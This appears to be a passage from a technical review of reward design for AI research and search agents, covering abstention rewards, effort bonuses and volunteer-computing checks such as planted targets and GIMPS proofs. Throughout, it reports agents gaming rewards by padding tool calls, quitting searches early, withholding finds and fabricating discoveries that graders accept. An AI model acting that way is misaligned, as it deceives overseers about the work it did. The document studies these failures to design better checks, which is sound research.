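| Training | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no reward for abstaining | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| From scratch, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
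| Cold start, no reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Cold start, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Cold start, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| Cold start, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

In the best setting, a cold start with γ at 0.2, AWA-RL removed 157 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and lost 23 correct ones. The fixed reward of 0.2 left almost the same number of wrong answers but lost 64 correct ones. Varying the reward by question therefore seems to help, though each setting has only one reported result. Zhang and colleagues also picked γ = 0.2 because it scored best on these same test questions, where it did only slightly better than 0.125.

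When trained from scratch, AWA-RL did not collapse at any value of γ, but with γ at 1 it did worse than training with no reward for abstaining. Accuracy fell to 32.2%, and precision was only 47.5%.

On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, the cold-start model abstained on 13.7% of the questions and answered 46.8% wrongly. On the easier 2WikiMultiHopQA, it abstained on 34.1% and answered 15.1% wrongly. A model that had learned to judge its own ability should have abstained most on the hardest questions, as the model trained from scratch did, with abstention rates of 38.7% on MuSiQue and 16.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The reward depends on estimated ability during training, but the model still has to learn to recognise signs of difficulty in new questions.

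### Repeated failure as evidence

Both methods treat the model's own failures as grounds for an abstention, but those failures are weak evidence that the answer cannot be found. *REIN* (2026), which uses a similar group test, notes that the test's result depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings, and does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

A model that solves a question one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, but would fail 24 attempts only 8% of the time. BAPO's extra rounds of attempts are meant to correct for this, but they stop as soon as one attempt abstains, so a model that abstains readily is tested less thoroughly.

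Abstentions also make the test easier to pass. Suppose one attempt belongs to a group of eight on a question that the model answers correctly in 20% of serious attempts. If the other seven all try to answer, there is a 21% chance that they all fail, so abstaining earns about 0.10 on average and answering earns 0.20. If the other seven all quit immediately, abstaining earns 0.50 and answering still earns 0.20. Training on the same question can therefore reinforce either habit, depending on which the model already has. This may be why BAPO needs the stage switch, which withholds the abstention reward until the model has learned to answer.

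If all eight attempts quit without searching, each earns 0.5, the same as if eight thorough searches had failed. Because all eight rewards are identical, training neither reinforces nor corrects the quitting.

Pan and colleagues avoid part of this problem in TIAR by calculating the success rate only from attempts that gave an answer. Quitting then does not directly lower the model's estimated ability, but the estimate is crude when only one or two attempts gave an answer.

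AWA-RL avoids the problem more fully because it measures p before the model has learned to abstain. But *SAAS* (2026), which trains agents to avoid unnecessary searches, points out that a boundary taken from the original model goes out of date as the agent improves. It keeps its own boundary current by comparing attempts with and without search throughout training. In AWA-RL, an agent that has become good at a question can still earn the abstention reward set when it was weaker, and the batch correction pushes it back towards an abstention rate predicted from old results.

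Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding abstention according to ability could also make a model abstain more on subjects it handles badly, such as minority cultures. A research agent trained this way might abstain most often in the fields where it searches worst.

Liu and colleagues checked whether BAPO's abstentions were reasonable by giving the same questions to a model trained only for correctness. That model failed all five tries on 74.7% to 76.7% of the questions where BAPO had abstained. It answered the remaining quarter or so correctly at least once, but some of those abstentions may still have been sensible, because one success in five tries could be luck. The abstentions were also far from random, since the comparison model at 7B was wrong on 48% of all questions with a single try and would have failed on fewer with five.

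### The same credit for one search or six

Neither reward for abstaining depends on how much the agent searched first. In an example that Liu and colleagues present as a success, two agents were asked where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent trained only for correctness used all three of its searches, decided without evidence that the director was Ralph Pappier, and answered Shanghai. The BAPO agent searched once, found only other films about the Pampas, and answered "I don't know". That is better than inventing an answer, but the agent quit early, since it had two searches left and the question has a known answer.

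Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that abstained after much more work. The question was how long the highways are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted a certain guest. The agent searched six times and correctly identified the city as Nanjing. It found the right sentence in Wikipedia, but the number was missing from the stored text. It considered estimating the length from other figures, then abstained. The reference answer is 140 miles, so a grader with an answer key would count the abstention as a failure, even though it was an honest null result given the material the agent could search.

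AWA-RL does contain an indirect reward for effort. Another language model judges how much of the necessary evidence the agent cites, and also whether it cites irrelevant passages. The program normalises each score within the group and combines them as

2 × outcome + 3 × evidence covered − 1 × irrelevant citations.

Suppose half of a group abstains immediately without citing anything, while the other half finds and cites all the evidence but answers wrongly. The quitters gain 2 from the outcome and lose 3 for missing evidence, for a total of −1. The searchers get +1, so training favours searching.

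That protection disappears when there is no relevant evidence to find, because an agent that abstains after a thorough search then gets exactly the same reward as one that quits early. The evidence score also needs a list of the facts the agent should have found. Unlike some of the methods in the next section, neither method directly penalises an agent for searching too little.

### Deleting the evidence

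A developer has better grounds for rewarding a null result if they first remove the answer, as researchers do with impossible coding tasks. In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues hide the passages that state the answer and keep querying the search index until it no longer returns any. The agent earns 1 for abstaining when the answer is gone, 0 for abstaining when it is still there, and −0.1 for a wrong answer. They do not divide by σ, so the size of this penalty still matters.

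Two other steps encouraged searching. Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitated successful transcripts, and those that ended in abstention qualified only if they contained at least three searches. During reinforcement learning, the agent earned a bonus for retrieving the main evidence and the articles that lead to it. Those articles can still be available when the main evidence is missing, so an agent that finds them all and then abstains earns up to 0.15 more than one that quits at once. The bonus is therefore a simple effort-conditioned reward.

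The 7B agent abstained only modestly more often when the evidence was deleted (37.6% of questions) than when it was intact (27.8%). Some abstentions with intact evidence may have been honest, because an agent can fail to find something that exists. The bonus made little difference to abstention. In a single run without it, the agent abstained on 40.7% of the questions with deleted evidence, compared with 39.6% in the matching run with it.

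Yang and colleagues also tested the released AWA-RL model and recorded no abstentions, either on questions with deleted evidence or on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues had found an abstention rate of about 19% in their own tests, so the absence of abstentions may partly reflect how Yang and colleagues counted them or set up the test.

### Without an answer key

BAPO and AWA-RL both need a known answer to decide which attempts failed. In real research, a grader must judge each reported discovery without one, and it will sometimes accept a fabricated discovery. Under BAPO's rule, one accepted fabrication makes the question look answerable and removes the reward from every honest null result in the group.

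If seven attempts at a task with nothing to find report an honest null and one invents a discovery, catching the invention discourages it exactly as strongly as accepting it would reinforce it. Training therefore discourages fabrication only if q, the chance of catching it, is above one half. For selective reporting, the AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested reached that level only when it could see the logs and code. Even a grader that catches 80% of fabrications doesn't reliably protect honest reports when several attempts cheat. If three of the eight invent a discovery, there is a 49% chance that at least one is accepted, in which case the five honest nulls earn nothing.

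## Research agents pushed to search longer

Developers can also reward effort directly, by giving credit for searches or penalising attempts that stop too soon. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, show why an outcome reward may need such a term. They trained new versions of Search-R1 with two rewards. The exact-match reward is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, while the F1 reward gives partial credit for words the two share.

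Training with the F1 reward was unstable, and the model's score sometimes fell sharply. During these drops, the model answered far fewer questions, but the answers it gave were about as accurate as before. The reward had no penalty for missing answers. They earned zero, the same as wrong ones, so a guess with any chance of being right would have earned more on average. Xu and colleagues think the model drifted into giving no answer because this was simpler than working through a question.

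Their remedy, called F1+, adds two small penalties:

R = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer]

Each bracket equals 1 if the agent skipped that action and 0 otherwise. With the penalties, the model no longer avoided answering. Across seven question sets, the 7B model's average exact-match accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% it reached with the exact-match reward. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 32.1%.

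F1+ does little to reward honest null results. An agent can avoid the first penalty with a single search, and the second penalty makes any guess score at least 0.1 higher than no answer. Answering "I don't know" may avoid the second penalty, but it still scores no higher than a wrong guess.

### A penalty for stopping after two tool calls

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9B Qwen model to research questions about images and text, eventually with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. The reward is

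r = z × max(0, a + Δ).

Here a is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the answer, and z is 0 if the agent makes several tool calls in one round and 1 otherwise. The adjustment Δ deducts 0.10 for each of four faults:

1. The attempt fails after fewer than three tool calls.
2. The attempt fails and the agent used up a turn's token limit without acting or answering correctly.
3. The attempt fails and the agent kept repeating stock phrases.
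4. The agent repeats a search in the same or nearly the same words, even if its answer is correct.

Δ also adds 0.10 for a fully correct answer if the training environment did not have to tell the agent to use a tool.

An answer that scores 0.4 after two tool calls therefore earns 0.3. But a completely wrong answer scores 0, and the reward cannot go below zero, so the agent earns 0 whether it fails after two calls or after 75. The penalty for stopping early only affects answers that are partly right, so it would not make an agent search longer before reporting that it had found nothing.

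Tai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of these penalties. They compared other parts of the training, such as early guidance from a stronger model and a gradual increase in the number of rounds allowed. Three calls is also a low threshold for this agent, which averaged 14.3 tool calls per attempt in the first five training steps and 21.7 in the last five. Failed attempts used more calls than correct ones throughout. Allowing more rounds did not help by itself. A model that could use 75 rounds from the start did about as well in early tests as one limited to 25, then got worse.

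An outcome reward may also teach an agent to persist less, because it gives every step of an attempt the same credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that when a rollout group contains both successes and failures, each further retry in a failed attempt adds to the behaviour that training discourages, even if the retry itself works.

### Effort rewards that depend on the answer

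*SAAS* deals with the opposite problem, agents that search too much. In its experiments, an agent trained with an outcome reward soon searched on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches made the agent skip necessary ones too, and training collapsed around step 250.

The method therefore penalises surplus searches only when the answer is fully correct. The model attempts each question both with and without search. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search costs a small amount α. If only attempts with search succeed, the adjustment is

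−α × max(0, N − N_min),

where N is the number of searches in the attempt and N_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt. If neither case applies, there is no penalty. The training program switches the penalty on only after accuracy has stopped improving. A 3B model trained this way answered 45.8% of questions correctly with 1.13 searches on average. With the penalty on from the start, it made 0.95 searches and answered only 40.9% correctly.

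This penalty for searching too long doesn't apply when an agent finds nothing, so it gives the agent no direct reason to quit early. The method is less suitable for discoveries, because N_min is set by the successful attempt that used the fewest searches. If one attempt finds the answer with its first query, another that checks the same answer against a second source loses reward for the extra search, even though in research that check may be what makes the finding reliable.

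Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, pay for searching instead, but also only when the answer is at least partly right. Their agent earns an accuracy reward of up to 0.9 and a bonus of

min(0.005 × N, 0.15) × accuracy reward,

where N is the number of tool calls. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. They multiply it by the accuracy reward because paying for every call could encourage redundant searches, but this also means that an honest null earns no bonus.

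The cap on the bonus does not limit its influence on training, because the method, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. If all 16 attempts are correct, and 15 make ten calls while one makes 20, the longer one earns only 0.045 more reward but gets an advantage of about 3.87. The trained 9B model beat its starting version by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. Nong and colleagues also changed how the agent handled long search histories, so it is unclear whether the bonus contributed to these gains.

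Failed attempts can earn credit for effort under the reward that Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, used to train a 4B search agent. A wrong answer in the correct format earns

0.1 + 0.2 × min(1, S/8) + 0.2 × min(1, P/16).

S is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and P is the same difference for queries to web pages. A language model decides which calls are redundant. An agent that answers wrongly without searching gets a reward of 0.1, while one that fails after a long and varied search can get 0.5. A correct answer gets at least 0.6, so a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one.

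Compared with a plain reward for correctness and format, this reward raised accuracy by 0.9 to 6.8 percentage points on four benchmarks, while the average output grew from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens. Rewarding effort in failed attempts can therefore improve an agent's answers. But after the same search, a wrong guess gets the same reward as an honest null, and because a guess might be right, the agent has an incentive to guess. A developer who wanted honest nulls would have to limit the credit to failed attempts in which the agent admits finding nothing.

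The table compares these rewards. The two middle columns assume a completely wrong answer in the correct format.

| Reward | Fails without searching | Fails after a long, varied search | Surplus searches in a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1+ (Xu and colleagues) | −0.1 | 0 | No effect |
| Long-MDR (Tai and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Lose 0.10 if a search is repeated |
| *SAAS* | 0 | 0 | Lose α each |
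| LexiHorizon (Nong and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | Earn up to 0.135 in total |
| Fathom (Singh and colleagues) | 0.1 | Up to 0.5 | Lose up to 0.5 if redundant |

### A minimum time for exploration

All these agents answered questions with known answers. In open-ended research, a developer can instead require a minimum amount of work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this after agents in pilot runs settled on an approach too early. They barred the agents from starting to write their papers for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agents had explored enough.

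Both agents still settled early. One, studying the personas of language models, had planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results in a quick test, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent, designing the shift detector, committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. Both could check their remaining budgets at any time and were encouraged to use them, but the persona agent spent just over a third of its token budget and the detector agent about 40%.

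### An outside program that can reopen the search

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) did not let their agent decide when to stop. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in each region of the world. Although its instructions already required regional checks and detailed logs, it tended to write its report after one shallow pass, as soon as it had a defensible idea. An extra paragraph suggesting that it borrow ideas from other fields changed what it tried but not how soon it stopped.

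The researchers then ran the agent inside a separate monitoring program. When the agent reaches a decision, the program waits until the result files are complete, then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, also GPT-5.5. The program can then leave the agent alone, send it a correction or reopen a run that the agent has ended. A run counts as finished only when the program records it as finished.

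In one run, the program rejected a result that looked complete and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. None justified a change, and the program then certified that the original model should stand. In another run, it blocked the agent from stopping at a candidate whose improvement was within the noise. The first run is especially relevant because the program required more work but not a discovery. The program also recorded what the agent had tried and why each attempt failed, which makes the null result more useful to other researchers.

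The evidence comes from very few runs, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often the program changes an outcome. They also did not train the agent on the program's decisions. If they had, the agent might have learned to produce whatever extra work satisfied the judge.

### Padding

This is the central objection to rewarding effort. If a developer pays for searches, steps or hours, an agent can supply them without investigating anything. The incentive model shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer pays R0 only for nulls with enough recorded effort, and padding the record costs the agent g. Honest work costs c, as before. An agent that pads receives R0 − g, so working is at least as good when

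πd(R1 − R0) ≥ c − g.

In the earlier example, the gap between R1 and R0 had to be at least 12.5 without an effort check. If padding takes a tenth as much effort as real work, the check lowers that minimum only to 11.25. If padding takes as much effort as real work, the minimum falls to zero, so the developer can reward nulls and discoveries equally without making padding more attractive than real work.

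Models also easily learn to repeat tool calls. For example, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7B model to answer chemistry questions using software tools. One version of the reward gave credit for the required calls but did not penalize extra ones. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of cases it ran out of calls without answering. When the reward also counted the share of calls that were necessary, the model made about three calls per question and always finished. This fix requires a list of the necessary calls, which nobody has for an open research question.

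Some agents pad their responses even when they aren't directly rewarded for it. Singh and colleagues describe agents that were rewarded only for correct answers but ended up repeating identical tool calls while their accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues found something similar when their prompt required the model to reason inside special tags. Shortly before training collapsed, responses with more tags tended to earn more reward, and the model began adding tags with little or nothing useful in them.

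Padding can also fool a grader that looks for a certain pattern of work. *Lean4AgenticRL* rewards coding agents for following a sound workflow, which can include several rounds of fixing and retesting. An agent can imitate this by running the same test command several times. The researchers therefore added automatic checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only deduct reward, so an agent cannot earn anything by gaming them. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for a subtler case where the agent makes valid calls but ignores what they return, as DeepEyes did with the TV remote.

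Rewarding effort does not always produce obvious padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The model averaged about six. Its correct responses were longer than its incorrect ones (6.47 lines against 5.51), and a larger share of the lines in the correct responses contained arithmetic, so the model was not simply adding empty lines. These were short problems on which writing out the steps is useful anyway.

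Real extra effort may also achieve nothing. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) added a reward for length when its model began to think less before proposing research ideas. The thinking stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. Xu and colleagues compared two training algorithms on simple factual questions. Agents trained with one made 1.96 searches per question and agents trained with the other made 1.02, but both answered 52.0% correctly. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of a set of catapult puzzles in an average of 23.1 turns. With a collection of lessons from earlier attempts, it solved 82.7% in an average of 12.5 turns. A reward for the number of turns would have favoured the agent that was worse at experimenting.

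Longer searches can make fabricated positives more likely. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far coding agents' scores on a visible set of tests exceeded the real quality of their programs. This gap persisted as the agents kept working, and the worst cases often got worse. Repeated testing creates the same problem in research. If there is no effect, an agent that runs 60 independent tests instead of 20 raises its chance of at least one false positive from 64% to 95%. A developer who pays for more analyses therefore has to correct for their number.

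### Measures that are harder to pad

Counting distinct hypotheses is better than counting steps, because rerunning a script adds steps but no new hypothesis. The count still requires a way to decide which hypotheses are distinct. The check in Long-MDR compares only the wording of searches, so it would miss a paraphrase, while Singh and colleagues rely on a language model's judgement. The count also ignores how well the agent tested each idea. In the final review of the shift-detector paper, the AI reviewer objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

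Spending the whole budget does not guarantee a good test either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its budget in just over two days, spending most of it moving between hypotheses before it began to scale one up. It then reported a negative finding, again from experiments that were too small.

Statistical power measures this weakness directly. It is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a certain size if the effect exists, so it plays the role of d in the incentive model. Researchers often aim for a power of 80% with a significance threshold of 5%. For a comparison of two groups with n independent results each, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

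2.8 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of a single result. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the power.

Suppose an agent tests whether a new prompt changes how often a coding model solves its tasks. The model normally solves about half of them, so s is 0.5. A useful null report might read:

> The model solved 408 of 800 tasks with the new prompt and 400 of a different 800 with the old one. The difference is 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −3.9 to 5.9). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

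An agent that stopped after 50 tasks per prompt could also report "no significant difference", but the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be 28 points. It would have only an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. If one prompt in ten makes a 7-point difference and the others make none, a null result from the larger experiment lowers the chance that this prompt is one of them from 10% to about 2%, compared with about 9% for the smaller experiment.

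A developer could therefore give R0 only if the detectable effect is below a limit set in advance. The developer has to set the limit, because an agent that chose its own could pick 28 points and stop after 50 tasks. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many results. Testing several hypotheses also increases the data needed for each one. If the agent tests six and a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by six, each test needs about 54% more results to detect the same effect.

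The grader also has to count independent results. An agent could run the same 50 tasks 16 times each and report 800 results per prompt. If r is the correlation between runs of the same task and m is the number of runs per task, n results are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 800 results are worth about 94, and the detectable effect is about 20 points instead of 7. The grader can calculate this from the raw results, whereas it might not notice the problem in the agent's summary.

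This measure suits experiments with numerical results. For a review of files or documents, the closest equivalent is coverage. High power also doesn't show that the experiment ran correctly. If a bug made the agent use the old prompt for both groups, 800 tasks would produce a precise but worthless null result. To catch such a bug, the developer could have the agent also test a prompt known to make a large difference, and accept the null only if the experiment detects that difference.

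## Volunteer computing: planted targets and certificates for work that found nothing

A developer can test whether an agent's method works by giving it an experiment whose outcome the developer already knows. If the agent cannot tell which experiment that is, the developer can also check whether the agent did the work. Computer scientists applied this idea in 2001 to volunteer computing, in which a project splits a calculation among thousands of volunteers' personal computers. Many of these projects search for something rare, so almost every honest report is a null result. A volunteer can send the same report without doing the calculation and still claim credit.

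SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, had signed up three million users by May 2001. It paid them nothing but ranked them on a public web page, and some cheated to rise in the ranking. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reports that fewer than 1% of the work units showed signs of tampering. Even so, the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half of its resources went into finding cheats. The project began processing each piece of data several times and comparing the results.

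Duplication has two weaknesses, which Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, points out. Running every task twice halves the useful work, and two cheats who agree on the same false answer pass the comparison. Goodrich's own method catches every cheat, even if up to 5% of the participants are working together. It has three rounds:

1. The supervisor arranges the participants in rings of four, and each one repeats the task of the next. A cheat beside an honest participant produces a mismatch, so a ring without mismatches is either all honest or all cheats. At least 15 in 16 of these rings must be honest.
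2. The rings without mismatches repeat one another's tasks, following a network designed so that one large group must agree throughout. This group is too big to consist of cheats.
3. Members of that group check the remaining participants.

The method takes a lot of computing, since participants do each task six or twelve times in Goodrich's examples. It also assumes that nobody who does honest work will vouch for a cheat. Goodrich recommends it only where a single undetected cheat would do too much harm.

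### Paying for markers found along the way

Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, looked for checks that take the supervisor very little work. In their model, a supervisor divides a large set of inputs among participants, who each have to calculate a function f for every input in their share. A screening program picks out the results worth reporting, and a payment rule sets the reward based on the report. Participants are rational, so they skip work whenever that leaves them better off.

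The main example is a search for a secret key. The function f encrypts a known message with a key, and the supervisor has the encrypted text and wants the key that produced it. Because f is one-way, calculating the output for a given key is easy, but the only practical way to find a key for a given output is to try keys until one fits. If 1,000 participants share the search, 999 of them will honestly report that they found nothing.

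Their simplest scheme uses "magic numbers". The supervisor designates certain outputs of f as markers. These have no value in themselves, but they occur at random, and a participant can find them only by calculating f. The participant reports every input that gives a marker, and the supervisor checks each one with a single calculation and pays for it.

Suppose a participant has a million keys to try, and one output in 10,000 is a marker. A full search finds 100 markers on average and half a search finds 50, so average pay rises in proportion to work. But the count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the supervisor can't reliably distinguish a participant who skipped a tenth of the keys from an honest one who was unlucky. The scheme removes the profit from skipping work but doesn't prove that a participant tried every key.

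Magic numbers are a reward for effort, like the search bonuses in the previous section, but a participant cannot pad them, because finding another one takes as much calculation as the real search. In the incentive model, this means the effort of padding, g, equals the effort of the work, c.

### Planted targets and decoys

Golle and Mironov's stronger schemes use planted targets, or "ringers", to let participants prove that they did most of the work. The supervisor picks n random inputs from a participant's part of the search, calculates their outputs, and lists these together with the output whose input it wants to find. The participant has to return every input that gives an output on the list. The supervisor pays only if the participant returns all n planted inputs.

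The participant cannot tell which output on the list is the real target, so withholding a find is also risky. Du and Goodrich (2005), in *Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing*, call participants who withhold finds "hoarding" and those who skip tasks "lazy". A research agent that finds a fault but reports a null is hoarding, and planted faults would expose it as long as it could not tell them from real ones.

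Plain ringers have a loophole, because a participant who knows how many there are can stop after finding the last one. If n ringers are placed at random in the search, the last one turns up on average after n/(n + 1) of the work. Golle and Mironov give the resulting coverage as 1 − 1/n, which is 0.90 for ten ringers. The participant can skip the rest without losing pay, even though the real target may be there.

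Their remedy is to add decoys, or "bogus ringers", which are outputs that no input in the participant's share produces. Every list contains 2n planted targets and decoys in total, and the number of real targets varies between n and 2n. With n = 10, a list has exactly 10 real targets with probability 1/2, 11 with probability 1/4, and so on, down to 1 in 1,024 for all 20. The participant never learns which of the outputs it hasn't matched are decoys.

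Suppose a participant has done 90% of the search and found ten targets. The chance that none remain is 0.95^11, or about 57%. Stopping would save a tenth of the work at a 43% risk of losing all the pay, so a participant whose pay at least covers the full cost of the work should carry on. The guaranteed coverage is

1 − 1/(n × 2^(n+1)) − (4/n)^n.

The first deduction is for participants who find all 2n targets and know they can stop. This happens with probability 1/2^n, and they skip about 1/(2n) of the search. The second is an upper limit on the chance that n targets turn up within the first 1/n of the search, when so much work remains that stopping early might be worth the risk. For n = 10, the deductions are about 0.00005 and 0.0001, so coverage is about 0.9998, compared with 0.90 without decoys. The supervisor plants only 11 real targets on average instead of ten. But the guarantee is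 weak for small n. For n = 5, it is only 0.67, below the 0.80 for plain ringers.

### Where there is nowhere to hide a target

Golle and Mironov's schemes need targets that a participant cannot recognise without doing the work. This rules out yes/no tests. If the only outputs are "prime" and "not prime", a list of outputs cannot hide anything, and the supervisor would have to plant numbers that it already knows to be prime. The schemes also fail for step-by-step calculations, where each step needs the previous result, because there is only one starting value and so no set of inputs in which to hide a target.

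In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen extended planting to other kinds of task. They require that participants cannot tell planted inputs from others, however many tasks they complete, and do not know how many inputs are planted. They also warn that targets that seem hidden in theory can be easy to spot in practice.

Even a small change to a key search can make planting difficult. If the participant knows the original message, the supervisor can encrypt it with any key and add the result to the list. But if the participant has only the encrypted text and must report any key that decrypts it into plausible language, the supervisor has to find false keys that also do this. This may take more work than giving every task to two people.

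For optimisation problems, Szajda and colleagues use real results as planted targets. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, participants look for the shortest route through a set of cities. The supervisor first gives a small share of the tasks to two participants each and keeps the best routes they agree on. It then plants these routes in the remaining tasks. If the first batch contains 2% of the tasks, it is practically certain to include at least 100 of the best 10,000 routes. The supervisor calculates nothing itself, but the project takes at least twice as long because the tasks go out in two waves.

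The instructions can still reveal the targets. If the supervisor asks for routes of exact lengths, participants can tell which ones it planted. If it asks for the ten best routes, a planted route may not make the list, so its absence doesn't prove that a participant skipped the work. Szajda and colleagues favour asking for every route below a certain length, which hides the planted ones but may produce too many reports.

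In simulations that rely on random numbers, the supervisor can use a secret seed, or starting value, to check participants' work. The supervisor runs the simulation once with that seed, then includes it in the list of seeds sent to each participant. A participant who skips a fifth of the list and invents the results has a one in five chance of skipping the seed that the supervisor can check. That one run is enough to test every participant. But if the lists are otherwise different, two participants who compare them can see which seed they share.

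For step-by-step calculations, Szajda and colleagues used partial duplication instead of planting. Five participants might share four tasks, each divided into segments. In every segment, one task goes to two participants, and the supervisor compares their results before shuffling all the tasks for the next segment. Someone who cheats in all of five segments has a 92% chance of being caught, and someone who cheats in two has a 64% chance. This takes 25% more computing than no duplication, while duplicating every task would take 100% more. The method is weak against a participant who cheats once, and an undetected false result becomes the starting point for the next segment.

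### The search for Mersenne primes

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is an extreme case of a search that almost always finds nothing. Mersenne primes are prime numbers of the form 2^p − 1, such as 7 and 127, and only 52 are known. GIMPS reports that its volunteers have found 18 of them since 1996. Planted targets are useless here, because each task tests a single number and anyone can look up the known primes.

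GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the chance that a candidate with an exponent of about ten million is prime at roughly 1 in 91,623, after a preliminary search for small factors. GIMPS pays $3,000 for a discovery, so at those odds a test would earn about three cents on average, and it can take up to a month on a volunteer's computer. Most members join for the thrill of a possible discovery. GIMPS also shares the credit. When GIMPS (2024) announced the largest known prime, 2^136,279,841 − 1, it thanked the thousands of volunteers who had tested millions of numbers that were not prime, and the official list of discoverers ends in "et al."

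For most of its history, the project used the Lucas–Lehmer test. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2 and takes the remainder after division by the candidate, 2^p − 1. The candidate is prime if the remainder is zero after p − 2 steps. For 127, which is 2^7 − 1, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0.

A volunteer could report "not prime" without doing any of this and almost always be right. GIMPS therefore requires the report to include the last 64 bits of the final remainder, called the residue, which someone who has not done the calculation has almost no chance of guessing. The server has no correct residue to compare it with, so GIMPS gave the same number to a second volunteer and compared the two residues. If they differed, it repeated the test until two matched.

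The second test took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later. It was necessary even with honest volunteers, because about 1.5% of tests that reported no serious problem were wrong, as were about half of those that did report one. To guard against faults in the program, the two tests shifted the starting number by different random amounts, so they worked on different data. In September 2025, volunteers finished double-checking all candidates below the 50th Mersenne prime, seven and a half years after its discovery.

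### A proof that costs a hundredth of a second run

In 2018, GIMPS switched to a different test with a built-in check that catches nearly all hardware errors. Volunteers could still forge results, so GIMPS kept running each test a second time. In 2020 it added a proof, based on work by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak, that another volunteer can check with less than 0.5% of the work of repeating the test.

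The new test is a long chain of squarings. Starting from a number x, the volunteer squares it, takes the remainder after division by the candidate N, and repeats this T times to reach a result y. If N is prime, theory gives the value that y must have, so any other value means that N is not prime. The proof has to convince a checker that y really is the end of the chain:

1. The volunteer reveals z, the value halfway along the chain. The original claim now consists of two shorter ones, that T/2 squarings lead from x to z and that T/2 squarings lead from z to y.
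2. The checker picks a random number r.
3. Both sides combine the two claims into one, that T/2 squarings lead from x^r × z to z^r × y. If both shorter claims are true, so is this one. If either is false, the combined claim will almost certainly be false too, provided that N has a suitable structure.
4. They repeat the process with the combined claim, halving the chain each time, until it is short enough for the checker to calculate directly.

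After eight halvings, 1/256 of the squarings remain, about 0.4%. The volunteer doesn't have to wait for the checker to choose r, because both can calculate it from the earlier messages using a function whose output the volunteer can't control.

For example, with N = 101, x = 2 and four squarings, the chain is 2, 4, 16, 54, 88, so the halfway value is 16 and the result is 88. With r = 3, the combined claim is that squaring 2³ × 16 twice gives 16³ × 88. Modulo 101, these numbers are 27 and 80. The checker squares 27 twice, gets 22 and then 80, and accepts. If the volunteer had claimed a result of 89, the second number would have been 35 instead of 80, and the checker would have rejected the claim.

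This gives a null result a certificate. For example, GIMPS's *PrimeNet Exponent Status* shows that one volunteer reported on 11 September 2025 that 2^332,194,979 − 1 was not prime, and another certified the proof three days later. GIMPS stopped assigning new candidates for the old test in April 2021, but it still has years of double-checks to finish, and these could reveal a missed prime.

### Honest errors and deliberate ones

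*Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, shows that the versions of the proof used by GIMPS and PrimeGrid, a similar project, reliably catch honest errors such as hardware faults but offer no guarantee against deliberate cheating. GIMPS's description of the proof as one that "cannot be faked" is therefore too strong, though people at both projects knew about this limitation.

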